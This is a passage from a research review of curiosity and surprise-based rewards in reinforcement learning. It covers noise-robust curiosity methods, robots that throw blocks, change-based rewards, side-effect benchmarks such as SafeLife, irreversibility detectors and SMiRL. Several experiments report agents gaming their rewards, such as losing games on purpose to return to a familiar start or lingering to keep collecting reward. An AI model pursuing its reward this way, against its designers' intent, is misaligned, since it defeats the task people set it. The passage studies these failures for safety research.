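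Noise subtraction did badly here, though it had done well in its inventors' tests. It covered the least ground even without noise, so attraction to noise can't fully explain the poor result. Its settings may not have suited the task, since Mavor-Parker and colleagues report that λ needed tuning in their six-room maze. Researchers tend to know their own method better than the ones they compare it with, so a good result from a method's inventors is weaker evidence than a good result from a rival.

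In six Atari games, Hou and colleagues added two idle actions that displayed random photographs. The agents also received the game's points as a task reward. With the photographs available, the learning-progress agent's score fell by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and rose by 0.3% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. An agent that measured novelty by a learned distance had been the best at *Space Invaders* without the photographs, but lost its entire score with them. In a separate test on *Montezuma's Revenge*, learning progress monitoring began to score within 20 million steps, while the other methods tested needed at least 40 million to reach similar scores.

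### Subtracting the error that will remain

An agent that updates its model on one observation may get worse at predicting others. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, therefore start from a more ambitious reward, the improvement in the model's error over everything the agent has ever observed. Computing this at every step would be far too slow, but most of the terms cancel when they add up the rewards over the whole of training. Suppose that the error on one observation is 10 when the agent first sees it and then goes to 7, 8 and 3. The improvements are 3, −1 and 5, which add up to 7, the difference between the first error and the last. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, then

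total reward = sum over all steps of (error when observed − error at the end of training)

So the agent can earn the same total from a much simpler reward at each step, its current error minus the error that will remain when training ends. The agent can't know the final error in advance, so a small network called the critic estimates it. After each update of the main model, the critic trains on the error the updated model still makes. Prediction-error curiosity is the special case in which the designer assumes the final error is always zero.

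Bhaskara and Wang tested this on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell showed the agent 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, every cell had a fixed pattern, and in the right half the pixels were random on every visit. The agent started just inside the random half and took 35,000 steps. The main measure was the model's average error on the 450 fixed cells, where a model that guessed 0.5 for every pixel would score about 7.07. These are averages over five runs:

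| Intrinsic reward | Final error on fixed cells | Share of last 5,000 steps spent in the fixed half |
|---|---|---|
| True noise level subtracted | 1.74 | 95.3% |
| Critic network | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Critic as a lookup table | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Random network distillation on the agent's position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
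| Visit counts | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| Random network distillation on the pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |

The agent with prediction-error curiosity stayed in the random half and learned nothing useful about the other half. Random network distillation did well when its networks saw the agent's position, which becomes familiar after a few visits, but terribly when they saw fresh random pixels, which never become familiar. One-step learning progress also did worse than random movement. It compares the error before and after a single update, and that difference is very noisy. Hou and colleagues introduced their error model to avoid that kind of comparison, so this result doesn't count against their method. It does show that rewarding progress isn't enough if the agent measures it badly.

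Random movement is a stronger baseline here than it would be in most environments, because the grid has no walls and the fixed half is adjacent. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the visit-count agent's poor result to time spent among the random cells, but in the table that agent spent less time there than the one that moved at random, which learned far more. The lookup-table critic also did very well despite spending two thirds of its last 5,000 steps on noise. Perhaps the order of visits matters, because the model trained on one observation at a time and could forget earlier ones.

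The critic's estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true noise level by step 400. This was the easier part, because a model that has learned only to guess 0.5 everywhere already has an error equal to the noise level on those cells. Lowering the estimate for the fixed cells was harder, and that estimate fell only as the main model improved.

### Explaining the outcome afterwards

*Curiosity in Hindsight* asks whether an outcome makes sense to an agent afterwards, rather than whether the agent could have predicted it. Suppose someone bets that a die will land on six, and loses. They couldn't have predicted the loss, but they can infer that the die landed on a number from one to five, and the loss then follows from the rules of the game. Someone who didn't know the rules couldn't make that inference, and might learn something from another bet.

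The method uses two networks. After each step, the generator looks at the situation, the action and the outcome, and writes a short code z. The reconstructor then tries to work out the outcome from the situation, the action and z. The agent's reward combines two penalties that training tries to reduce:

reward = (1/λ) × reconstruction error + dependence of z on the situation and action

The second term stops the generator from copying the whole outcome into z, which would make the reconstruction error zero for everything, including things the agent had never learned about.

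In the room with the button and the lever, z is allowed to record which of the four pictures came up, because that doesn't depend on the agent's action. Once the reconstructor has learned what the four pictures look like, pressing the button earns no reward. The box's position depends on the lever, so z isn't allowed to contain it, since it would reveal the setting the agent chose. The reconstructor therefore has to learn how the lever works, and the agent earns a reward until the reconstructor has learned this.

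The DeepMind researchers added this to BYOL-Explore, an existing agent with prediction-error curiosity. They tested it in a grid world with various kinds of randomness and in Atari games with sticky actions. The modified agent set a record for exploring *Montezuma's Revenge* with sticky actions and matched the original agent without them. The sticky-action tests complement the television tests, because sticky actions disturb ordinary movement and an agent can't escape them by leaving one button alone.

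Ermolov and Sebe (2020), in *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, hope to remove noise earlier, when the agent summarises what it sees. Their network learns to give similar summaries to images that are close together in time. Random pictures on a television would then all get roughly the same summary, which would be easy to predict. They argue this but didn't test it with a television.

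### Limiting the reward, or doing without it

A designer can also leave the intrinsic reward as it is and control how much it counts. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, require the agent to maximise the sum of the two rewards without earning less task reward than the best possible agent would. Nobody knows what the best possible agent would earn, so they train a second policy on task reward alone and use it for comparison. The main policy maximises

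(1 + α) × task reward + intrinsic reward

A higher α gives the task more weight relative to curiosity. α rises when the agent earns less task reward than the comparison policy and falls when it earns more.

Chen and colleagues mostly used random network distillation as the intrinsic reward. Curiosity helps greatly in *Montezuma's Revenge* but does harm in *James Bond*, where points are easier to find. The constrained agent matched the better of training with or without curiosity in each game, and they report consistent gains across 61 Atari games. The method does not distinguish noise from other distractions, so these results concern distraction in general.

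The constraint offers little protection when task reward is sparse, which is when an agent needs it most. In a maze with one distant goal, both policies earn zero until one of them finds it, so comparing them gives no reason to raise α, and the agent can watch television indefinitely. The constraint also allows noise that doesn't reduce task reward, so an agent that had finished its task could keep pressing the button.

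Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied an agent that has no separate curiosity reward. The agent receives a single goal, learns a list of numbers to represent each state, and heads for states whose numbers are similar to the goal's. At first nearly every state is similar to the goal by this measure, but states along unsuccessful paths gradually become less similar, so the agent moves on to places it hasn't tried.

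A goal-directed agent and an agent that used random network distillation plus a reward for reaching the goal both had to cross a maze with four rooms. In one room, each agent's observation included an extra number that changed at random at every step and that the agent couldn't influence. The agent with random network distillation spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as the goal-directed agent, even after finding the goal.

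The effect on success was much smaller. Without the noise, the goal-directed agent reached the goal in 98% of attempts and the other agent in 90%. The noise lowered these rates by about 8% and 11%. An agent can thus waste a lot of time on noise and still usually finish its task, so a researcher who checked only the success rate would miss most of the effect.

Bastankhah and colleagues also divided the maze into cells, counting each value of the random number as a separate cell. The agent with random network distillation visited 91% of the cells, and the goal-directed agent visited 36%. About three quarters of the cells were in the noisy room, where an agent could visit new ones just by standing still, so these percentages are largely another measure of the time each agent spent there.

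### What the repairs cost and where they fail

The methods differ in the kinds of noise they have faced and in what a designer has to add:

| Method | Noise in the main tests | Addition to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Noise subtraction | Action-triggered | A second output for the prediction network |
| Learning progress monitoring | Already present and action-triggered | An error model |
| Critic | Already present | A small critic network |
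| Hindsight | Several kinds in a grid world; sticky actions | A generator and a test of what its code reveals |
| Constrained weighting | None added | A second policy |
| Goal-directed agent | Already present | None, but it needs a goal |

The additions take fairly little compute. The main alternative is to train several models and reward the agent where their predictions differ. Models that have seen enough static all settle on the same average prediction, so the difference disappears. But each extra model takes roughly as much compute to train as the first, and *Curiosity in Hindsight* notes that the predictions of large models often converge too early.

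A less obvious drawback is that an agent generally has to sample noise before it can discount it. If the critic's estimate for some place is too low, the reward stays high and the agent keeps returning until the estimate is right. Bhaskara and Wang present this as a self-correcting loop, which is reasonable on a grid where nothing can break. With action-triggered noise, the agent presses the button many times to learn that pressing it is pointless. In a building with a hundred different noisy machines, the agent might repeat this for each machine, unless it could generalise from one to the next.

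Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that their noise estimates may be wrong for unfamiliar observations, which are the ones a curious agent should look for. The agent may get stuck if the estimate is too low, or avoid a new place it could have learned about if the estimate is too high, especially with η = 2.

A weak model causes a related mistake, because training pushes v towards the network's actual squared error, which includes bias as well as noise. An agent with a weak model would soon lose interest in a device that displays the digits of π, even though the digits aren't random. Learning progress monitoring has the same problem, since it gives no reward when the model can't improve.

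Bhaskara and Wang regard this as an advantage, because it directs a limited model towards things it can learn. It should also help prevent disorder, since an agent that ignores whatever it can't predict has little reason to produce more of it. However, the agent may stop exploring something important that it would have understood with more practice or a larger network.

### Damage that an agent can learn from

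There is fairly good evidence that these methods weaken the attraction to noise. The tests included action-triggered noise in several environments and, in *Bank Heist*, noise that an agent created without the researchers building it in. But they measured visited states, game scores and prediction errors, not what the agent changed or broke.

An agent that has never knocked over a vase will predict the result badly, but it can learn to predict it better. Because this uncertainty is reducible, a method that removes only the reward for noise still rewards the agent for breaking the vase. The reward fades once the agent has broken enough vases to learn what happens. This improves on surprisal, but it doesn't prevent the early breakages. A more capable agent might also create its own supply of learnable surprises, as in the encryption objection to compression progress.

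Hou and colleagues came closest to testing harm with a maze containing lava, where they measured how often agents reached the goal. Stepping into the lava ended the attempt. Learning progress monitoring did about as well as prediction error with inverse-model features, and both did much better than the other methods. Rewarding progress therefore had no clear advantage over rewarding prediction error when agents could learn about the danger. The success rate also doesn't measure how many times an agent fell in before it learned to avoid the lava.

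Bastankhah and colleagues ran another test in which the agent fully controlled the distraction, so there was no noise to discount. They added a third dimension to the maze that was irrelevant to the task, and the agents could move through it freely. The agent with random network distillation explored 65% of the enlarged space, compared with 40% for the goal-directed agent, a difference of about 332 cells. The first agent tried many more things that its task didn't call for, which is harmless in an empty maze but could cause costly damage in a room full of equipment.

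They also kept the goal-directed agent out of a room by setting the numbers representing every state in that room to the exact opposite of the goal's. The agent took another route both during training and afterwards. This protects the room's contents whether or not the agent could learn from them, but the designer has to know in advance which room to protect.

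## Experiments with objects and fragile environments

Sancaktar, Piater and Martius (2023) observe in *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play* that novelty-seeking agents tend to favour "chaotic" motion. Simulated robots throw, flip and poke objects, and neglect lining them up or stacking them. A thrown block's landing place is hard to predict because a tiny difference in the grip changes the whole flight. The flight is still deterministic, so a curiosity reward that discounts noise would not discount throwing.

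### Why curious robots throw things

Sancaktar and colleagues studied a simulated robot arm at a large table with six blocks. During "free play" the robot had no task. It trained several models of how the arm and the blocks move, and used them to plan 20 to 30 steps ahead. Its reward was the disagreement between the models, measured as the variance of their predictions.

Disagreement between models normally protects an agent from fixating on a noisy television, but it works much less well with tumbling blocks, because the models have slightly different errors and a tumble magnifies the differences between their predictions.

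Suppose two models' predictions of a block's position start 0.1 mm apart. During a slow push, the gap might grow by 0.1 mm a step, reaching about 2 mm after 20 steps. During a tumble, it might grow by 30% a step, reaching 19 mm. The reward is the variance of the predictions, which grows with the square of the gap, so after 20 steps it is roughly 80 times as large for the tumble as for the push. Better models reduce this reward only slowly. If their predictions start half as far apart, the tumble reaches any given level of disagreement less than three steps later.

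A perfect model would remove the reward, and Sancaktar and colleagues attribute the preference for chaos to imperfect models combined with limited planning. But planning further ahead can also make the disorder worse. A comparison robot that also sought disagreement but planned only one step ahead interacted with the blocks less, probably because one step gives the disagreement too little time to grow.

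The unpredictability came from ordinary objects and the way this robot handled them. The robot made its surroundings less predictable even though it had no television, button or other source of randomness to exploit.

### Rewarding regular arrangements

As a remedy, Sancaktar and colleagues add a reward for order. For every pair of blocks, they measure how far apart the two are from left to right and from front to back, and round both distances. If p(x) is the share of pairs with the relation x, then

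regularity reward = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

This is the entropy of the relations with its sign reversed, so the reward is highest when the same relation keeps recurring. Four blocks make six pairs:

| Arrangement of four blocks | Relations among the six pairs | Regularity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Six different ones | −2.58 |
| Square | Three, with two pairs each | −1.58 |
| Evenly spaced row | Three, with three, two and one pairs | −1.46 |
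| Two towers of two | Two, with four and two pairs | −0.92 |
| One tower of four | One, for all six pairs | 0 |

The tower gets the highest reward because the measure ignores height, so stacked blocks count as being in the same place. If the designer includes height, a tower and a row get the same reward. What counts as order therefore depends on how the designer describes the scene.

During free play the robot maximised

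reward = regularity + λ × disagreement

with λ set to 0.1. Regularity alone (λ = 0) didn't work as well. The robot would make something like a spaced-out row, which it couldn't improve within its planning horizon, and then leave the blocks alone for the rest of the episode. Disagreement alone produced more flipping, and the blocks spent less time in the air. With both rewards, the robot more often moved several blocks at once, and it held blocks up or stacked them more.

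Afterwards, Sancaktar and colleagues gave the robot new tasks, which it had to solve by planning with the models it had learned during free play. These are average success rates over five runs:

| Reward during free play | Tower of 3 | Two towers of 2 | Pyramid of 5 | Pyramid of 6 | Moving 6 blocks to set places | Throwing | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularity and disagreement | 75% | 77% | 49% | 18% | 90% | 32% | 63% |
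| Regularity alone | 64% | 62% | 25% | 10% | 74% | 21% | 65% |
| Disagreement alone | 40% | 52% | 14% | 2% | 90% | 49% | 73% |
| Random network distillation | 7% | 14% | 2% | 0% | 91% | 42% | 82% |

Adding regularity to the reward nearly doubled the success rate for the three-block tower and made the robot worse at throwing. Flipping also got worse, but the drop was within the variation between runs. Since the first and third rows differ only in the reward, the reward must have changed what the robot practised. The poorer throwing is indirect evidence that the robot rewarded for disagreement alone had practised throwing a lot.

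A simulation with six blocks is good for comparing rewards because researchers can hold everything else fixed. They can't learn much about damage from it, though, because the blocks don't break, each episode lasts only 100 steps, and the robot receives the exact position of every object. Nobody else is using the table, so scattered blocks don't inconvenience anyone. A robot that throws blocks here might also throw glasses, but the experiment didn't include fragile objects or give the robot a reason to avoid breaking them.

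A robot that maximised the regularity reward would still disturb its surroundings, for example by stacking the cups and papers on somebody's desk. The reward also differs from surprise minimisation, which rewards familiar situations rather than orderly ones. In one test the researchers put a three-block pyramid out of the robot's reach, and in 73% of 15 attempts the robot built a copy, because repeating a pattern increases regularity. The robot would earn this reward whether or not its owner wanted another pyramid.

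### Using a vision-language model to pick what is interesting

The regularity reward needs a list of objects and their positions, which a robot with only a camera doesn't have. Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, instead use a vision-language model, an AI system that takes both pictures and text as input. Their method has four steps:

1. An agent explores with disagreement as its only reward and collects images.
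2. GPT-4 receives pairs of these images and picks the more interesting one in each.
3. A neural network learns to give every image a score that fits GPT-4's choices.
4. A new agent explores with a reward of interest + β × disagreement, where β is larger once the interest score passes a threshold.

The agent therefore first heads for something interesting, such as a key, and then tries new things with it.

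The test used a simulated desk with a drawer, a sliding cabinet, buttons, blocks and a ball. Over a million steps, the new agent handled most of the objects more often than an agent with disagreement alone. The latter mostly stretched its arm, although the block experiments might suggest that it would throw objects around. This robot learned from images, where its moving arm may have been a large source of disagreement, whereas the robot in the block experiments received the state of each object separately. So whether novelty-seeking leads to chaos among objects depends partly on what the agent observes.

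Sancaktar and colleagues mention that even the stretching could close the cabinet or push a block off the table as a side effect. The benchmark counted both outcomes as solved tasks.

Interest alone worked poorly as a reward. In a dungeon game where the agent had to fetch a key and open a chest, an agent rewarded only for interest often carried the key to the chest and then stayed there. Staying earned a reward at every step, and opening the chest would have ended the episode.

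The paper argues that purposeful exploration may be safer than aimless exploration, which can cause damage in the real world. This is plausible, but the experiments measured interactions and task rewards, not damage. GPT-4 might also rate a picture of a smashed plate as more interesting than one of a whole plate.

### Rewarding change itself

Some methods reward an agent directly for changing things, whether or not it could have predicted the change. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, use

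reward = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √n(s′)

where φ turns a state into a list of learned features, s and s′ are the states before and after the action, and n(s′) counts visits to the new state during the current episode. The count stops the agent from earning a steady income by switching back and forth between two very different states.

In a maze with seven rooms, an agent rewarded for change received an average of 0.049 for opening a door, 0.018 for stepping forward and 0.007 for turning. Prediction-error curiosity gave nearly the same reward for all three actions. The difference mattered when the layout changed every episode. After training with no task reward in mazes with ten rooms, the agent rewarded for change explored every room, while the agent with prediction-error curiosity reached only the second.

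The reward for change also stayed high after 100 million frames of training, when the other intrinsic rewards had fallen close to zero. Raileanu and Rocktäschel count this as an advantage because the agent always has a reason to keep exploring. In a room full of vases it would be a drawback, because the agent could earn just as much from each new vase it knocked over, whereas a reward for learning would fade once the agent knew what a falling vase does.

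Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, reward rare changes rather than large ones:

reward = 1 / (N(s′) + N(c))

N(s′) counts how often the agent has reached the new state, and N(c) counts how often it has caused the same change anywhere. A step forward into a new place earns 1/1,000 if the agent has already seen that change 999 times. Opening a door earns 1/10 if the agent has seen that change nine times. Breaking a vase for the first time earns 1/2.

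This reward may make breakages especially attractive, because an object can break only once per episode, so the change stays rare. The counts also reset at random times to keep the reward from vanishing, and after a reset an old kind of breakage would count as new again.

The test environments contained keys, doors, boxes and balls, but nothing fragile. An agent trained without a task in three gridworlds was then transferred to ten, seven of which were new to it. It interacted with more objects and reached the goals more often than agents trained with each of four other intrinsic rewards. In realistic simulated apartments, where the agent could only walk around, it covered about twice as much ground as the others. *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) has since adapted the reward for agents that learn a model of their environment.

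Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that an environment may contain dangerous states or harmful objects that would make the agent curious during training. They point out that a self-driving car can't be allowed to run over pedestrians out of curiosity.

*ALAN* (Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak, 2023) reports the one test on a real robot, an arm placed in front of two toy kitchens. The software removes the arm from each camera image and compares the rest with the first image of the attempt. The robot gets rewards for visible change and for disagreement between models that predict the change. Removing the arm matters because a rival method that sought disagreement over the whole image spent its time learning about the arm.

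After about 100 to 150 attempts per object, the robot had to reproduce a goal shown in a picture, with ten trials for each:

| Reward during exploration | Open cabinet | Pick up knife | Open fridge | Open top shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement over the whole image | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Change alone | 70% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Change and disagreement about change | 100% | 60% | 70% | 80% |

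The robot learned useful skills from making changes. But during exploration, a human operator counted both lifting the pot and knocking it over as successes. People also had to step in when the knife or pan fell where the robot couldn't recover it. Mendonca and colleagues don't report how often this happened, although the number would roughly measure the mess the robot made.

Whether a large change is useful depends mainly on the environment. In the mazes, the agent had to open doors to reach the goal, and in the toy kitchens there was little it could damage. These experiments are good evidence that rewarding change makes agents handle objects more, but none of them tested whether the agents would leave a fragile object alone.

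### Measured damage in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a benchmark with fragile objects for studying side effects. Most agents tested in it had only a task reward, so their results concern damage done carelessly while pursuing a task, not damage caused by curiosity.

SafeLife is built on Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is either alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life. A living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours and otherwise dies. The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. It earns points for building patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. Green patterns don't affect its score, but many are fragile, and one misplaced cell can set off changes that destroy a whole pattern.

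To measure damage, the benchmark runs the board for another 1,000 steps after the agent has finished, so that slow damage is included. It then compares the green cells with those on a copy of the board where the agent never acted, which excludes changes that would have happened anyway. The comparison uses the earth mover's distance, roughly the effort needed to turn one pattern into the other by moving cells.

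Wainwright and Eckersley found that their trained agents did the tasks well but tended to cause large side effects. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, then asked what happens with more training. They trained two common algorithms, DQN and PPO, to build patterns, and tested each agent on 13,000 boards. They scaled the damage so that 0 means the agent disturbed no green cells and 1 means it destroyed all of them:

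| Agent and training steps | Tasks passed | Share of possible reward | Side-effect score | Exploration rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 5 million | 4% | 27% | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| DQN, 10 million | 10% | 42% | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| DQN, 30 million | 30% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| PPO, 5 million | 68% | 66% | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| PPO, 10 million | 68% | 68% | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| PPO, 30 million | 71% | 70% | 0.24 | 0.15 |
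| Random actions | 10% | 18% | 0.69 | 0.35 |

More training made the agents more capable but not reliably safer. DQN's pass rate rose sevenfold while its damage hardly changed. PPO became less destructive between 5 and 10 million steps and then stopped improving. The safest agent on average was the least-trained DQN, which passed only 4% of its tasks.

PPO agents did the most damage on boards where they earned a middling share of the possible reward, perhaps because they had only partly learned what to do there. They did little damage on boards where they earned almost all of the reward or almost none. Damage also rose with the exploration rate, a measure of how much of the board the agent covered.

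This last result is the most relevant to curiosity, since a reward for novelty is meant to make agents cover more ground. If it did so in SafeLife, agents might break more patterns. But Burden and colleagues warn that boards with few green cells are easier to explore, which complicates the comparison. A curious agent might also learn to walk around the patterns. The most destructive agent acted at random, so an agent can create a lot of disorder without being rewarded for it.

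### Penalising changes in what the agent could do

One remedy tested in SafeLife is attainable utility preservation. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the agent a second goal that has nothing to do with its task, and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue that goal:

reward = task reward − λ × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, nothing)|

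Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect for the second goal if it took action a now and then did its best. Q(s, nothing) is the same quantity if it did nothing for one step. With several extra goals, the penalty is the average over all of them.

Suppose the second goal is to have an intact vase on the table, and the agent could collect 10 points for it. Stepping aside leaves the 10 points attainable, so there is no penalty. Smashing the vase reduces the attainable points to 0, so the penalty is 10λ. An action that raised the attainable points from 10 to 20 would incur the same penalty.

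Penalising change in both directions avoids a problem with penalising empowerment, which is that an agent could escape the penalty by destroying its own options. It also discourages an agent from gaining abilities its task doesn't require. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which restates the method, adds that using absolute change helps to avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities.

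Nobody has to choose a meaningful second goal. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues used a network that compresses the whole view into a single number, and treated that number as the reward to preserve. They compared the resulting agent with a PPO agent that had no penalty:

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, fewer green cells | 28% | Higher |
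| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Building patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building patterns, with cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

Surprisingly, a single arbitrary goal works. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes many goals harder to reach, so almost any goal can be used to detect the loss.

The experiments also included a simpler penalty for every difference between the current board and the starting board. It protected green cells better than attainable utility preservation did in two of the three tasks without random cells, but it lowered the task reward. When new cells appeared at random, the board kept changing whatever the agent did, and the agent with this penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

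Attainable utility preservation needs a well-chosen λ. When Turner and colleagues raised it far enough, the agent stopped moving. The method also doesn't protect the environment while the agent is learning. The penalty didn't apply for the first 1.1 million steps of training, and the agent acted randomly for the first 100,000 of those.

These agents also had no curiosity reward. A designer could add the penalty to a curiosity reward, but the two would often conflict, since an agent can learn a lot from actions that change what it can do. A small λ might not stop a curious robot from throwing things, and a large one might stop it from exploring.

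### Detecting changes that can't be undone

An agent could instead learn which changes are irreversible and avoid only those. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people can usually tell whether a film is running backwards. Broken vases don't reassemble themselves, so a frame with more broken vases probably comes later.

They train a network h to give each state a number that tends to rise over time. Training maximises the average of

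[h(s′) − h(s)] − λ × [h(s′) − h(s)]²

over the steps of an agent that acts at random. The first term rewards an increase in h, and the second keeps the increase from growing without limit.

Take two states, and let α be the share of moves between them that go forwards. If d is the difference in h between them, the average is (2α − 1)d − λd², which is largest when

d = (2α − 1) / 2λ

If the agent moves back and forth equally often, α is 0.5 and d is 0. If it only moves forwards, α is 1 and d reaches its maximum of 1/2λ. The network thus measures how one-sided a change is, without labels for what counts as damage.

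In a small grid with vases, h jumped whenever the agent broke one but stayed flat while the agent walked around. The jumps were all about the same height, so h was in effect a count of broken vases. In the puzzle game *Sokoban*, where the player can push boxes but not pull them, h rose sharply when a box ended up against a wall. A designer can subtract β × max(h(s′) − h(s), 0) from the agent's reward to discourage such moves.

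Rahaman and colleagues also propose using h(s) − h(s′) as a curiosity reward. This favours states that random behaviour rarely produces, so the agent would gain reward for repairing a vase and lose it for breaking one. Unlike surprisal, it discourages the disorder that clumsy behaviour creates. It is less suitable for tasks that require irreversible steps.

The method works only if the environment has an arrow of time to learn. In a simulation of a car rolling in a frictionless valley, every motion was equally likely in reverse, so h was useless. What h learns also depends on the behaviour that produced the training data. If the data came from someone who repairs pottery, h might rank broken vases as earlier than whole ones. Random behaviour mostly avoids this problem, but a random agent explores complex environments poorly and may never find many of the things it could break.

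Adding random noise to the observations caused few problems, but adding a clock misled the network. Because a clock always moves forwards, h rose steadily even when nothing had broken, although the jumps for broken vases mostly remained visible. Irreversibility is also an imperfect proxy for harm, since a harmless action like cooking an egg can be irreversible, while an unwelcome one like moving someone's keys can be undone.

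Later methods try to make such detectors more practical. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to recognise situations that a robot can't recover from, such as an object that has fallen off the table. It gets its labels when someone steps in to reset the scene. An object on the floor stays there, so a binary search through 1,000 recorded states needs only about ten labels to find when it fell. *Learning to Undo* (2025) points out that an earlier type of detector considers only a fixed stretch of time and can't reverse a bad move. The paper adds a step that rolls the agent back, which is easy in a simulator but not after a real robot breaks a plate.

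*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested whether the vision-language model Qwen2-VL could recognise irreversible states from camera images. Asking the model directly produced almost no useful predictions. Newer models may do better, but the result is a reason for caution about methods like *SENSEI* that rely on a vision-language model's judgement of a scene. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal image features was highly accurate, so the information was present inside the model. But visual detectors did not transfer to very different kinds of manipulation, because failures in different tasks don't look alike.

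## Experiments that reward predictability, alone or together with surprise

If rewarding surprise makes agents create disorder, rewarding predictability should make them create order. Comparing the two rewards in the same environment tests this and shows whether an agent that seeks order is any safer.

### Rewarding familiar states

The best-known reward for predictability comes from Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, short for surprise minimising reinforcement learning. At each step:

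1. A simple probability model, fitted to the states the agent has seen so far in the episode, assigns a probability p(s) to the newest state s.
2. The agent receives log p(s), so familiar states earn more than unusual ones.
3. The model adds the new state to its record and updates.
4. The agent picks its next action. It sees the model's parameters as well as the state, so it can learn to put up with a strange state that will soon become familiar.

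In *Tetris*, for example, the model records how often each of the 40 cells on a small board has held a block. If a cell has been empty 90% of the time, the agent's penalty is 0.15 bits when the cell is empty and 3.3 bits when it is full. Because pieces keep falling, the agent can keep the board looking familiar only by clearing rows.

SMiRL can penalize changes that the agent predicts correctly, so it isn't quite the reverse of prediction-error curiosity. Suppose an agent keeps moving the box between its four places with the reliable lever. Prediction-error curiosity gives it no reward, because it can predict every move. SMiRL's model tracks only how often the box has been in each place, so the agent loses 2 bits of reward with every move. It would get more reward by leaving the box alone.

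Berseth and colleagues chose "unstable" environments, where unexpected things happen whatever the agent does. In two *Doom* maps, enemies shoot fireballs. A simulated humanoid slides towards a cliff, rides a treadmill, or stands on a pedestal while objects fly at it.

The SMiRL agent learned to play *Tetris* almost perfectly without losing, as well as an agent trained directly not to lose. It also learned to dodge fireballs, and with SMiRL's reward the humanoid braced itself at the edge of the cliff. Agents rewarded with prediction-error curiosity or random network distillation made increasingly varied patterns of blocks in *Tetris*, and their scores fell. With those rewards, the humanoid jumped off the cliff and the pedestal and rolled around on the treadmill, falling in as many different ways as possible.

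Berseth and colleagues also estimated the entropy of the states each agent visited. This table shows the difference from an agent that acted at random, averaged over three runs:

| Environment | Random network distillation | SMiRL |
|---|---|---|
| *Doom*, Defend the Line | −0.3 | −43.1 |
| *Tetris* | +1.5 | −11.9 |
| *Assault* | +11.3 | −56.9 |
| *Carnival* | +20.4 | −23.1 |
| *Gravitar* | +30.8 | −26.5 |
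| *Berzerk* | +17.2 | −2.9 |
| *River Raid* | −5.5 | +5.8 |

The results roughly match the reversal argument's prediction, except in *River Raid*. In the first two environments, the novelty reward made almost no difference because a random agent already encountered about as much variety. In four of the five Atari games, the reward raised entropy a good deal, and Berseth and colleagues report that it tended to cause many flashes on the screen. But an agent that travels more also visits more varied states, so these figures don't isolate the disorder an agent creates.

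### Control for the sake of predictability

The SMiRL agent often had to control its surroundings to keep them predictable. In *Carnival* it reduced the number of moving objects, and in *Assault* it hid on the left and shot enemy ships. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) put SMiRL in a gridworld with flashing lights and a switch that stopped them. SMiRL learned to use the switch, but an agent with random network distillation never did. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026), agents rewarded for surprise have the opposite incentive. They do best by keeping a random display switched on, even when they have nothing left to learn from it.

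Unlike an agent that maximises empowerment, an agent trained with SMiRL has no reason to use the switch except to turn the lights off. But it too may have a reason to lock other people out, since a person walking around a room makes the view less familiar. None of these experiments included people, so this is only an inference from the reward.

The SMiRL agent also learned to make its experience predictable by losing. In *Doom*, it ended the game as soon as possible because a new game put it back in a familiar starting position. The curious agents of Burda and colleagues had avoided dying because of that same familiarity. In *Tetris*, the SMiRL agent quickly stacked its pieces in a single tower and lost. Berseth and colleagues had to make the *Doom* agent invulnerable during training and make *Tetris* episodes continue after a loss. The good results in these two games therefore depended on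 blocking this easier way to earn the reward. On the cliff and the pedestal, the humanoid still learned to fall less when episodes had a fixed length.

### The dark-room objection

The standard objection to minimising surprise is that the best strategy would be to sit in a dark, empty room. Critics first raised it against the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that living things act to keep their long-run surprise low. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a recent version by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that there must be more to life than reducing surprise.

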